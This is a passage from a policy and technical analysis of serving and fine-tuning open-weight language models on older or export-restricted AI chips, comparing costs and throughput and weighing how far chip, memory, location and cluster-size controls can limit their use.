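The table does not rank the chips, because the models differ. The H20 and B300 rows share a model, and the H20 costs about twice as much and uses over twice the energy. This comparison is still rough, because a faster service on new chips can cost more than a slower one on H20s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives $0.30 per million total tokens at 50 tokens per second per user, or about $2.70 per million output tokens.

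The 910C looks good partly because R1 is a smaller model than V4-Pro and the rates come from Huawei's own tuned test. The SGLang test on H100s is a fairer comparison. At about 20 tokens per second per user on both chips, the 910C uses 0.78 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens and the H100 about 0.63, assuming each H100 and its share of the server together draw 1.3 kilowatts.

Workstation cards that hold the whole model do much better than a gaming card that relies on system memory. CloudRift puts the cost of running GLM-4.6 at $1.25 per million output tokens on eight RTX PRO 6000s, compared with $1.50 on eight H100s and $0.74 on eight B200s. CloudRift's test used prompts only as long as the answers, which lowers all three figures.

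Idle time can affect cost more than the choice of chip. Using the RTX 5090 computer for only two hours a day raises its cost from $4.20 to about $38 per million output tokens. Electricity is usually a small part of the cost, at around 20 cents per million tokens for the H20. An organisation that has already paid for its A800s spends about the same amount on each additional million tokens.

### How large the penalty is

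| Comparison | Load | Output per chip | Output per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and H20, V4-Pro | one request | 1.4 times | half |
| B300 and H200, R1 | 50 tokens/s per user | 1.8 times | equal |
| B300 and H200, R1 | 100 tokens/s per user | 4.9 times | 2.7 times |
| B300 and H20, V4-Pro | about 37 tokens/s per user | 5 to 9 times | 2 to 3 times |
| GB300 and H200, V4-Pro | many coding agents | 41 times | 22 times |

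Each figure is the newer chip's advantage. The figures in the single-request row apply if the numbers of chips are equal. In the H20 row at 37 tokens per second, the lower figures apply if the B300's rate includes prompt tokens, and the higher figures apply if it doesn't.

The last row comes from a test that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, or 61,400 and 2,600 per megawatt, when at least three-quarters of requests get 30 tokens per second or more. According to Artificial Analysis' description of the test, *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup itself, so the H200 probably has more room to improve. The power figures exclude other processors, networks and cooling.

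A large gap is still plausible because agents need so much memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes V4 tests in which the median request had 88,000 prompt tokens and only 413 output tokens. Most of the prompt repeats earlier turns, which a server doesn't have to process again if they are still in its cache. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was competitive per dollar with few users but ran short of memory with many. The same effect appears between newer chips. Under heavy load, eight B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, and 91% of prompt text was already in it. Eight B200s had room for 22 million, and the share was 73%, though they were serving about half as many sessions.

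*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports a larger advantage, with Blackwell chips producing 9.7 to 65 times as many R1 tokens per dollar as Hopper. It came out three days after the last of the H100 runs that produced the figure of 74 tokens per second, so its comparison very likely includes the same weak H100 results. For other models, SemiAnalysis reports smaller advantages, with the B200 producing 2.7 to 2.95 times as many tokens per dollar as the H200 on Kimi K2.5, and 4.0 to 8.2 times as many as the H100 on MiniMax-M2.5.

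A reasonable estimate of the cost penalty is therefore none for one user, one to eight times for moderate loads, and perhaps twenty times for a busy agent service.

### What each kind of hardware is enough for

| | One user | One organisation | Mass service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | Yes, with V4-Flash | Barely, at about 11 tokens/s each for eight users on L4s | No |
| A100 generation | Yes, from eight cards | Yes, with V4-Flash | No published case with current models |
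| H20 | Yes, including V4-Pro | Yes, with 32 cards for V4-Pro | Yes, at Ant Group |
| Huawei Ascend | Yes | Yes, from 16 chips | Yes, at Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek |

Two modified gaming cards can fine-tune a large model by training adapters, but only on a few million tokens. Of the four kinds of hardware, only Ascend has a published full-parameter fine-tuning run on a current model as large as V4-Pro.

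All the systems that work have enough total memory for the weights, even if some of it is ordinary system memory. They also depend on sparse models. If V4-Flash used all its weights for every token, the RTX 5090 computer would have to read about 130 gigabytes from system memory per token, which would take well over a second instead of about a twentieth of a second.

None of the results came from running standard software unchanged. Successive software versions more than doubled V4-Pro's throughput on H20s, and the Shenzhen team nearly tripled its training speed on 910Cs. The skill required varies widely. One person can install FreeToken on a desktop, while the Shenzhen paper has 65 contributors. Published code reduces the skill needed for serving more than for full-parameter training, where someone still has to diagnose faults across hundreds of chips.

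The hardware differs more in prefill than in single-request decode. In the comparison table, single-request decode ranges from about 22 to 332 tokens per second, excluding the B300. Prefill ranges from 50–70 tokens per second for Kimi K3 on a home computer to 26,030 per chip for V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950DT. Differences between the models account for part of that range, but someone who mostly asks short questions will notice the slowness of old hardware much less than someone who runs agents on long documents.

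### Are open models outgrowing cheap memory?

| | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest open model, parameters | 671 billion (December 2024) | 2.8 trillion (July 2026) | 4.2 times |
| Its published weights | about 671 GB | 1,561 GB | 2.3 times |
| DeepSeek's Flash model | 145 GiB (April 2026) | 475 GiB (September 2026) | 3.3 times |
| The same, without lookup tables | 145 GiB | 292 GiB | 2.0 times |
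| Nvidia's top gaming card, memory | 24 GB (2022) | 32 GB (2025) | 1.3 times |

The largest models are growing faster than the memory on gaming cards. DeepSeek-V3 would fill the memory of 21 RTX 5090s, and Kimi K3 would fill that of 49. Hyperstack, a cloud company that measured K3's files, reports that the official vLLM instructions recommend at least eight B300s.

Memory needs grew more slowly than parameter counts because developers moved from eight-bit to four-bit weights. They can't easily halve the weights again, since the 2-bit versions of K3 are noticeably less accurate. Without better compression, the next doubling in parameters will probably double the memory needed.

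The Flash models are a popular size, but they quickly outgrew desktop computers. V4-Flash fits on a desktop with 192 gigabytes of system memory, and Zheng and colleagues used it for their main tests because it was the largest model that fitted in system memory on all their machines. V4.1-Flash needs a workstation or server. At $15 per gigabyte, enough memory for its 511 gigabytes of weights costs about $7,700, more than the whole V4-Flash computer. Memory is also tight on data-centre cards. The settings in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* for V4.1-Flash on eight H100s limit the context to 262,144 tokens. With speculative decoding, they also cap the service at 64 requests, because the usual memory settings left no room for a cache.

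The lookup tables are the easiest part to move to slow memory, because each token needs only a few short rows from them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* recommends keeping them in system memory when running on four H200s, which doesn't change the output and leaves 38.5 GiB per card for the cache. If future models store more of their knowledge in such tables, a model's total size will become a worse guide to how much expensive memory it needs.

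Better small models also offset some of the growth. Both V4.1-Flash and the July version of V4-Flash have overtaken the larger V4-Pro. Someone with a fixed amount of memory can therefore expect to run better models over time, but probably fewer of the largest ones.

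## Chip controls as a means of limiting use after release

Chip controls do little to stop a person or company from running an open model whose weights are already public. An organisation can run one on eight to 32 older chips, and China probably has thousands of sets that size. The controls have more effect on how many people a country can serve at once and on when the next open model arrives. Moonshot AI reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all its overseas computing power.

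### Why researchers looked to chips

The idea of governing AI through its hardware predates today's large open models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known general treatment, with nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. The idea is attractive partly because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few companies can make, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

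Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of how abilities spread:

performance = *f*(money spent on training compute)

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better every year, so reaching a given performance costs less and more developers can afford it (the access effect). The same budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead (the performance effect). Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first at a few large developers, and Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing those developers can address the worst risks "at least for a time".

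Releasing the weights removes the delay, because anyone who downloads them gets the performance without paying for the training. Pilz and colleagues call this irreversible proliferation. For example, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have taken one fast chip about a thousand years, but eight H20s can run it.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated from data up to August 2025 that frontier performance takes 6 to 12 months to reach models that run on a single gaming card. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond in December 2024. By July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model small enough for one card, scored 74%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer. But it may also be shorter, because the estimate covers small models and a desktop with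 enough system memory can now run the much larger V4-Flash.

The best open models of any size are closer to the frontier. They have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills.

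### Why controls have little hold over released models

Much of the hardware is already in China, including perhaps 100,000 A800s and large numbers of H20s, and Huawei makes more Ascends every month. A new export rule can't remove these chips from the country.

Users also don't need many chips, since one or two servers can run V4-Pro. Fine-tuning can take more, but one group can do it for everyone else.

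The rules also use the wrong measure for a single user, because TPP poorly predicts how fast a chip decodes one request. The B300 has about 23 times the H20's TPP but was only 1.42 times as fast in that test. The government partly corrected this with its 2025 letter about the H20.

Some harmful uses need little computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At the estimated costs for older hardware, $1,000 pays for about a week on eight H20s or four months on a desktop with an RTX 5090. If those machines produce tokens about as cheaply as Epoch AI bought them, a small company could finish an attack before users received the update, but someone with one gaming card would finish long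 after. That person could instead buy the tokens from a company that hosts the model.

### What a shortage of chips still limits

Chip controls most clearly limit the number of users. At the rates measured in the coding-agent test, 100,000 GB300s could serve 5.75 million agents running V4-Pro, and 100,000 H200s could serve 140,000. Better software would probably raise the H200 figure, but even a fivefold improvement would bring it only to 700,000. A country without the newest chips can therefore give many companies a strong open model and still be unable to give every office worker several agents.

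The shortage also seems real. DeepSeek had to limit access to V4-Pro while it waited for Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI found that worldwide demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

This limit weakens over time for any fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten per year. Some of that drop comes from cheaper and better chips and from competition between sellers, neither of which helps someone stuck with old hardware. The rest comes from better algorithms, which let the same chips serve more people at the same quality. Owners of new chips get these improvements too, so they keep their lead, as the performance effect predicts.

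A chip shortage also slows large-scale reinforcement learning, because the model must generate so much text. Sixteen H20s, each producing 584 tokens per second, would need over three years to generate a trillion tokens. A thousand would need about 20 days. A small group can therefore use old chips to train a model on a narrow set of tasks, but it can't repeat the broad reinforcement learning that a developer does before release. A large Chinese company can repeat it, but each experiment takes longer and costs more, so the company can try fewer ideas.

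### Moonshot's estimate

Chip controls may matter most for models not yet released. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that without overseas chips Moonshot would expect to need at least a year between major releases, instead of its usual six months.

The number is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. A developer that loses some of its chips can wait for better algorithms to make up for them, and the wait in years is roughly:

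delay = ln(old compute ÷ remaining compute) ÷ ln 6

Losing half its compute would delay a developer by about 4.6 months, losing 60% by six months, and losing 90% by 15 months. Moonshot's estimate would therefore fit a company that does somewhat more than half its computing abroad. These figures probably understate the delays, since finding better algorithms also takes chips.

The estimate warrants caution because its sources are anonymous, and a company affected by a rule may gain from exaggerating the damage. It also assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas access, but the November rule still allows small rentals and lets the government license larger ones. Controls also don't fully block access to restricted chips. Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that, according to the US government, Moonshot bought Blackwell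 systems and rented foreign clouds to help train its models.

Still, the rule had an effect within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times gives a late-October market price of $7.72 per hour for a B300. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,200 B300s for a year, ten times the number at which the rule begins to require a licence. Moonshot probably still wants more chips, because it plans to build a model significantly larger than K3, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

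Chips are only one cause of delay, because Chinese developers also rely on distillation from American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls, because it lets a developer draw on abilities that an American company paid to create. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made distillation harder. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A Business Times source partly blames these safeguards for the delay and says the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

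If Moonshot did slow to one release a year, its newest model would be six months old on average, compared with three months now. That is a modest change for users, who could also switch to DeepSeek or Z.ai. The effect would be larger if the rule slowed all Chinese developers, or if each delayed model were also further behind the frontier when it came out.

Chip scarcity may also push developers towards models that are easier to run. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, an organisation with old chips is better off with GLM-5.4 than it would have been with GLM-5.5, which might not have fitted on its machines.

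### Individuals, companies and states

Whether the controls work depends on whose use they are meant to limit.

| Argument | Individual | Company | State service for millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough hardware is already available | Yes | Yes, in most cases | Only for part of the population |
| A small installation is enough | Yes, at low speed | Yes | No |
| Limits on arithmetic miss what matters | Yes | Partly, because long prompts need arithmetic | No |
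| Controls limit the number of users or agents | No | They raise the cost | Yes |
| Controls slow large-scale reinforcement learning | Not relevant | Yes | Yes, but the state can claim chips first |
| Controls delay the next open model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chip controls do almost nothing to limit individuals' use of released models. The rules don't restrict gaming cards below the TPP limit, and someone without suitable hardware can use a hosted model. Controls affect individuals only by delaying new models.

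A company that wants an assistant for its staff can also run one on old chips, though these cost more per token under load and need more engineering. But if it wants thousands of agents working all day, it competes with everyone else for chips and may have to use a smaller model.

State services are harder to classify because a government can take chips from other users. Ten thousand coding agents would occupy about 7,000 H200s at the measured rate, which a large state could set aside for an army or an intelligence agency even during a shortage. Controls would instead hurt lower-priority companies and public offices. But no reallocation of old chips would be enough for a service used by hundreds of millions of people. Controls therefore limit economic growth from AI more effectively than they limit a government's most important security projects.

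### Controls on memory

If decode depends on memory, one response is to regulate memory too. The United States already does this in some cases, such as the letter about the H20 and the limits on high-bandwidth memory for Chinese chipmakers. A broader rule could add memory bandwidth or capacity to the general definition of a controlled chip.

A hypothetical memory bandwidth limit of 3,000 gigabytes per second per chip would cover the H20, at 4,000, but not the 80-gigabyte A100, at 2,039, or the RTX 5090, at 1,790. Buyers could combine more of the slower chips to make up the difference, since eight A100s have a total of about 16,000 gigabytes per second. A limit low enough to prevent this would also cover gaming cards, which people buy for other reasons.

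A limit on memory capacity would have a similar weakness. It would force users to spread a model over more cards, which adds cost and communication between them. But offloading systems would let users avoid the limit by keeping most of the weights in ordinary system memory. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict the memory in every server.

Memory controls should still limit full-parameter post-training and services with many users, which need memory for many KV caches. Controls are probably most effective when applied to chip manufacturing. Withholding high-bandwidth memory from Huawei reduces the number of large AI chips it can make, whatever people later use them for.

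### Location checks and customer checks

A location check would help a government find smuggled chips. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Limited by the speed of light, a signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower, so the method can show that a chip is near a server in Singapore but not which building it is in.

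Location checks don't work on chips that lack the necessary key or software, which include most of the older hardware in use. Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to update their chips' firmware, and that remote checks probably have security flaws that owners could exploit. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand secret cheating by states, with weaker versions possible in months. Even a perfect location check would not detect a customer in Beijing remotely using a chip in Malaysia.

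Customer checks address that case. Under the November rule, data centres are expected to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including the customers' direct and indirect owners, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Checking the owners matters because the tenant may be acting for someone else. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba.

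These checks suit large rentals, because a contract for thousands of chips attracts attention. Someone who wants to run one released model may need only eight or sixteen chips, which is well below the rule's threshold and available from many cloud companies. Lowering the threshold to eight would force these companies to investigate a huge number of ordinary customers. Providers also learn little about what a tenant does with a rented server unless they inspect the traffic, which would remove much of the privacy that leads companies to run open models themselves. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule also leaves open how the government will measure whether enforcement works.

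### Where a 16-chip limit would fall

The furthest-reaching proposals would limit clusters everywhere, including in the United States. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a more detailed draft. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

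One H100-equivalent is 989 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or a TPP of 15,824. An H20 has 148 teraFLOP/s, so a machine with eight counts as:

8 × 148 ÷ 989 ≈ 1.2 H100-equivalents

The arithmetic alone would allow an operator to keep 106 H20s together without monitoring. That would be a serious loophole, because 32 H20s are enough to serve V4-Pro to a small organisation.

The draft closes much of this gap because its definition covers clusters with "computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". It gives the memory of 16 H100s as 1,280 gigabytes. The table shows the maximum number of chips that stays within each limit.

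| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Most chips by arithmetic | Most chips by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 37 | 40 |
| A100, 80 GB | 0.32 | 50 | 16 |
| H20, 96 GB | 0.15 | 106 | 13 |
| H20, 141 GB | 0.15 | 106 | 9 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 21 | 10 |
| B300 | 3.4 | 4 | 4 |

Counting memory makes the limit eight to twelve times stricter for the H20. Two machines, each with eight 96-gigabyte cards, have 1,536 gigabytes in total and would need monitoring. A cluster of 1,000 complete 910Cs, the most that the Shenzhen post-training project is likely to have used, equals about 758 H100s in arithmetic, or 47 times the limit. Its memory is 100 times the limit. If the city government was counting dies, both multiples halve, but the cluster is still far over the limit.

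One machine with eight 141-gigabyte H20s has 1,128 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so it stays outside the system even though it can run V4-Pro. The draft counts only accelerator memory, so a desktop that relies on system memory stays outside even more easily. The two RTX 5090s that ran Kimi K2 count as 64 gigabytes, although their server has more than a terabyte of system memory.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly prevent people from using weights that are already public, but write that governments can prevent large modifications. The draft agreement bans further training above 10²³ operations on models that exist when it takes effect, and requires approval above 10²². For V4-Pro, these thresholds correspond to about 340 billion and 34 billion tokens of full-parameter training. A billion-token job would use 3% of the lower threshold.

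The memory limit would therefore do more than the training thresholds to bring full-parameter training of V4-Pro under supervision, because it needs 20 times the permitted memory. LoRA training would often remain unsupervised, because eight A100s should be enough to train adapters for V4-Flash and their combined 640 gigabytes is below the limit.

Enforcement gets harder as clusters shrink. Scher and colleagues think authorities can find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The thresholds would also have to keep falling as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, the figure they use, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about two within two years to give the same protection. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and the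 draft restricts AI research partly to prevent that.

The agreement aims to prevent the creation of a superintelligence while letting people keep using existing AI, rather than to limit today's open models. Scher and colleagues say that if a released model were already dangerous to run, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as training. Given the hardware results, inspectors would have to look for single servers, and perhaps for desktops with unusual amounts of memory.

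### Acting before release

The alternative is to decide which models may be released before anyone can download them. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, remove some material from its training data, or offer it only through a hosted service at first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require tests of large models and use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences. In the Firefox case, preparing defences might mean shortening the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

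This approach has the advantage of acting before release, when a government has to deal with perhaps a dozen companies, each with a large and visible stock of chips, rather than everyone with a suitable machine. If a hosted trial of a few months turned up a serious problem, the developer could also still withhold the weights, which nobody can recall once they are out.

But withholding weights has real drawbacks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models commercially successful. Without such models, customers would have fewer alternatives to a handful of American companies. A hospital or law firm that can't send its files to an outside service could no longer run a strong model in its own building. Independent researchers would also lose out, because nearly all the work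 on older chips described here, by university groups and hobbyists as well as companies, began with someone downloading the weights.

Open models can also help defenders. The ability to turn a security fix into an attack can also help the maintainers of small projects find flaws in their own code, and many of them could not afford a closed model or might not get access to one. Defenders of open models can fairly add that closed models reach the same abilities only months earlier. Keeping one model closed achieves little if a rival releases an equally capable one in the next quarter.

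These arguments are strongest for models whose abilities are already common. They are weaker for the first open model that can do something both new and very harmful, because defenders have had no time to prepare. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what a model can do when tested, and would allow most releases. People would still have to agree on the tests, and a developer could miss an ability that users later bring out by fine-tuning.

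The United States would also have trouble imposing such a rule on the largest open models, where it matters most, because their developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, answer to the Chinese government. US chip restrictions can delay these companies' next models and make them more expensive, but only Beijing or the companies themselves can require a test before the weights go online.
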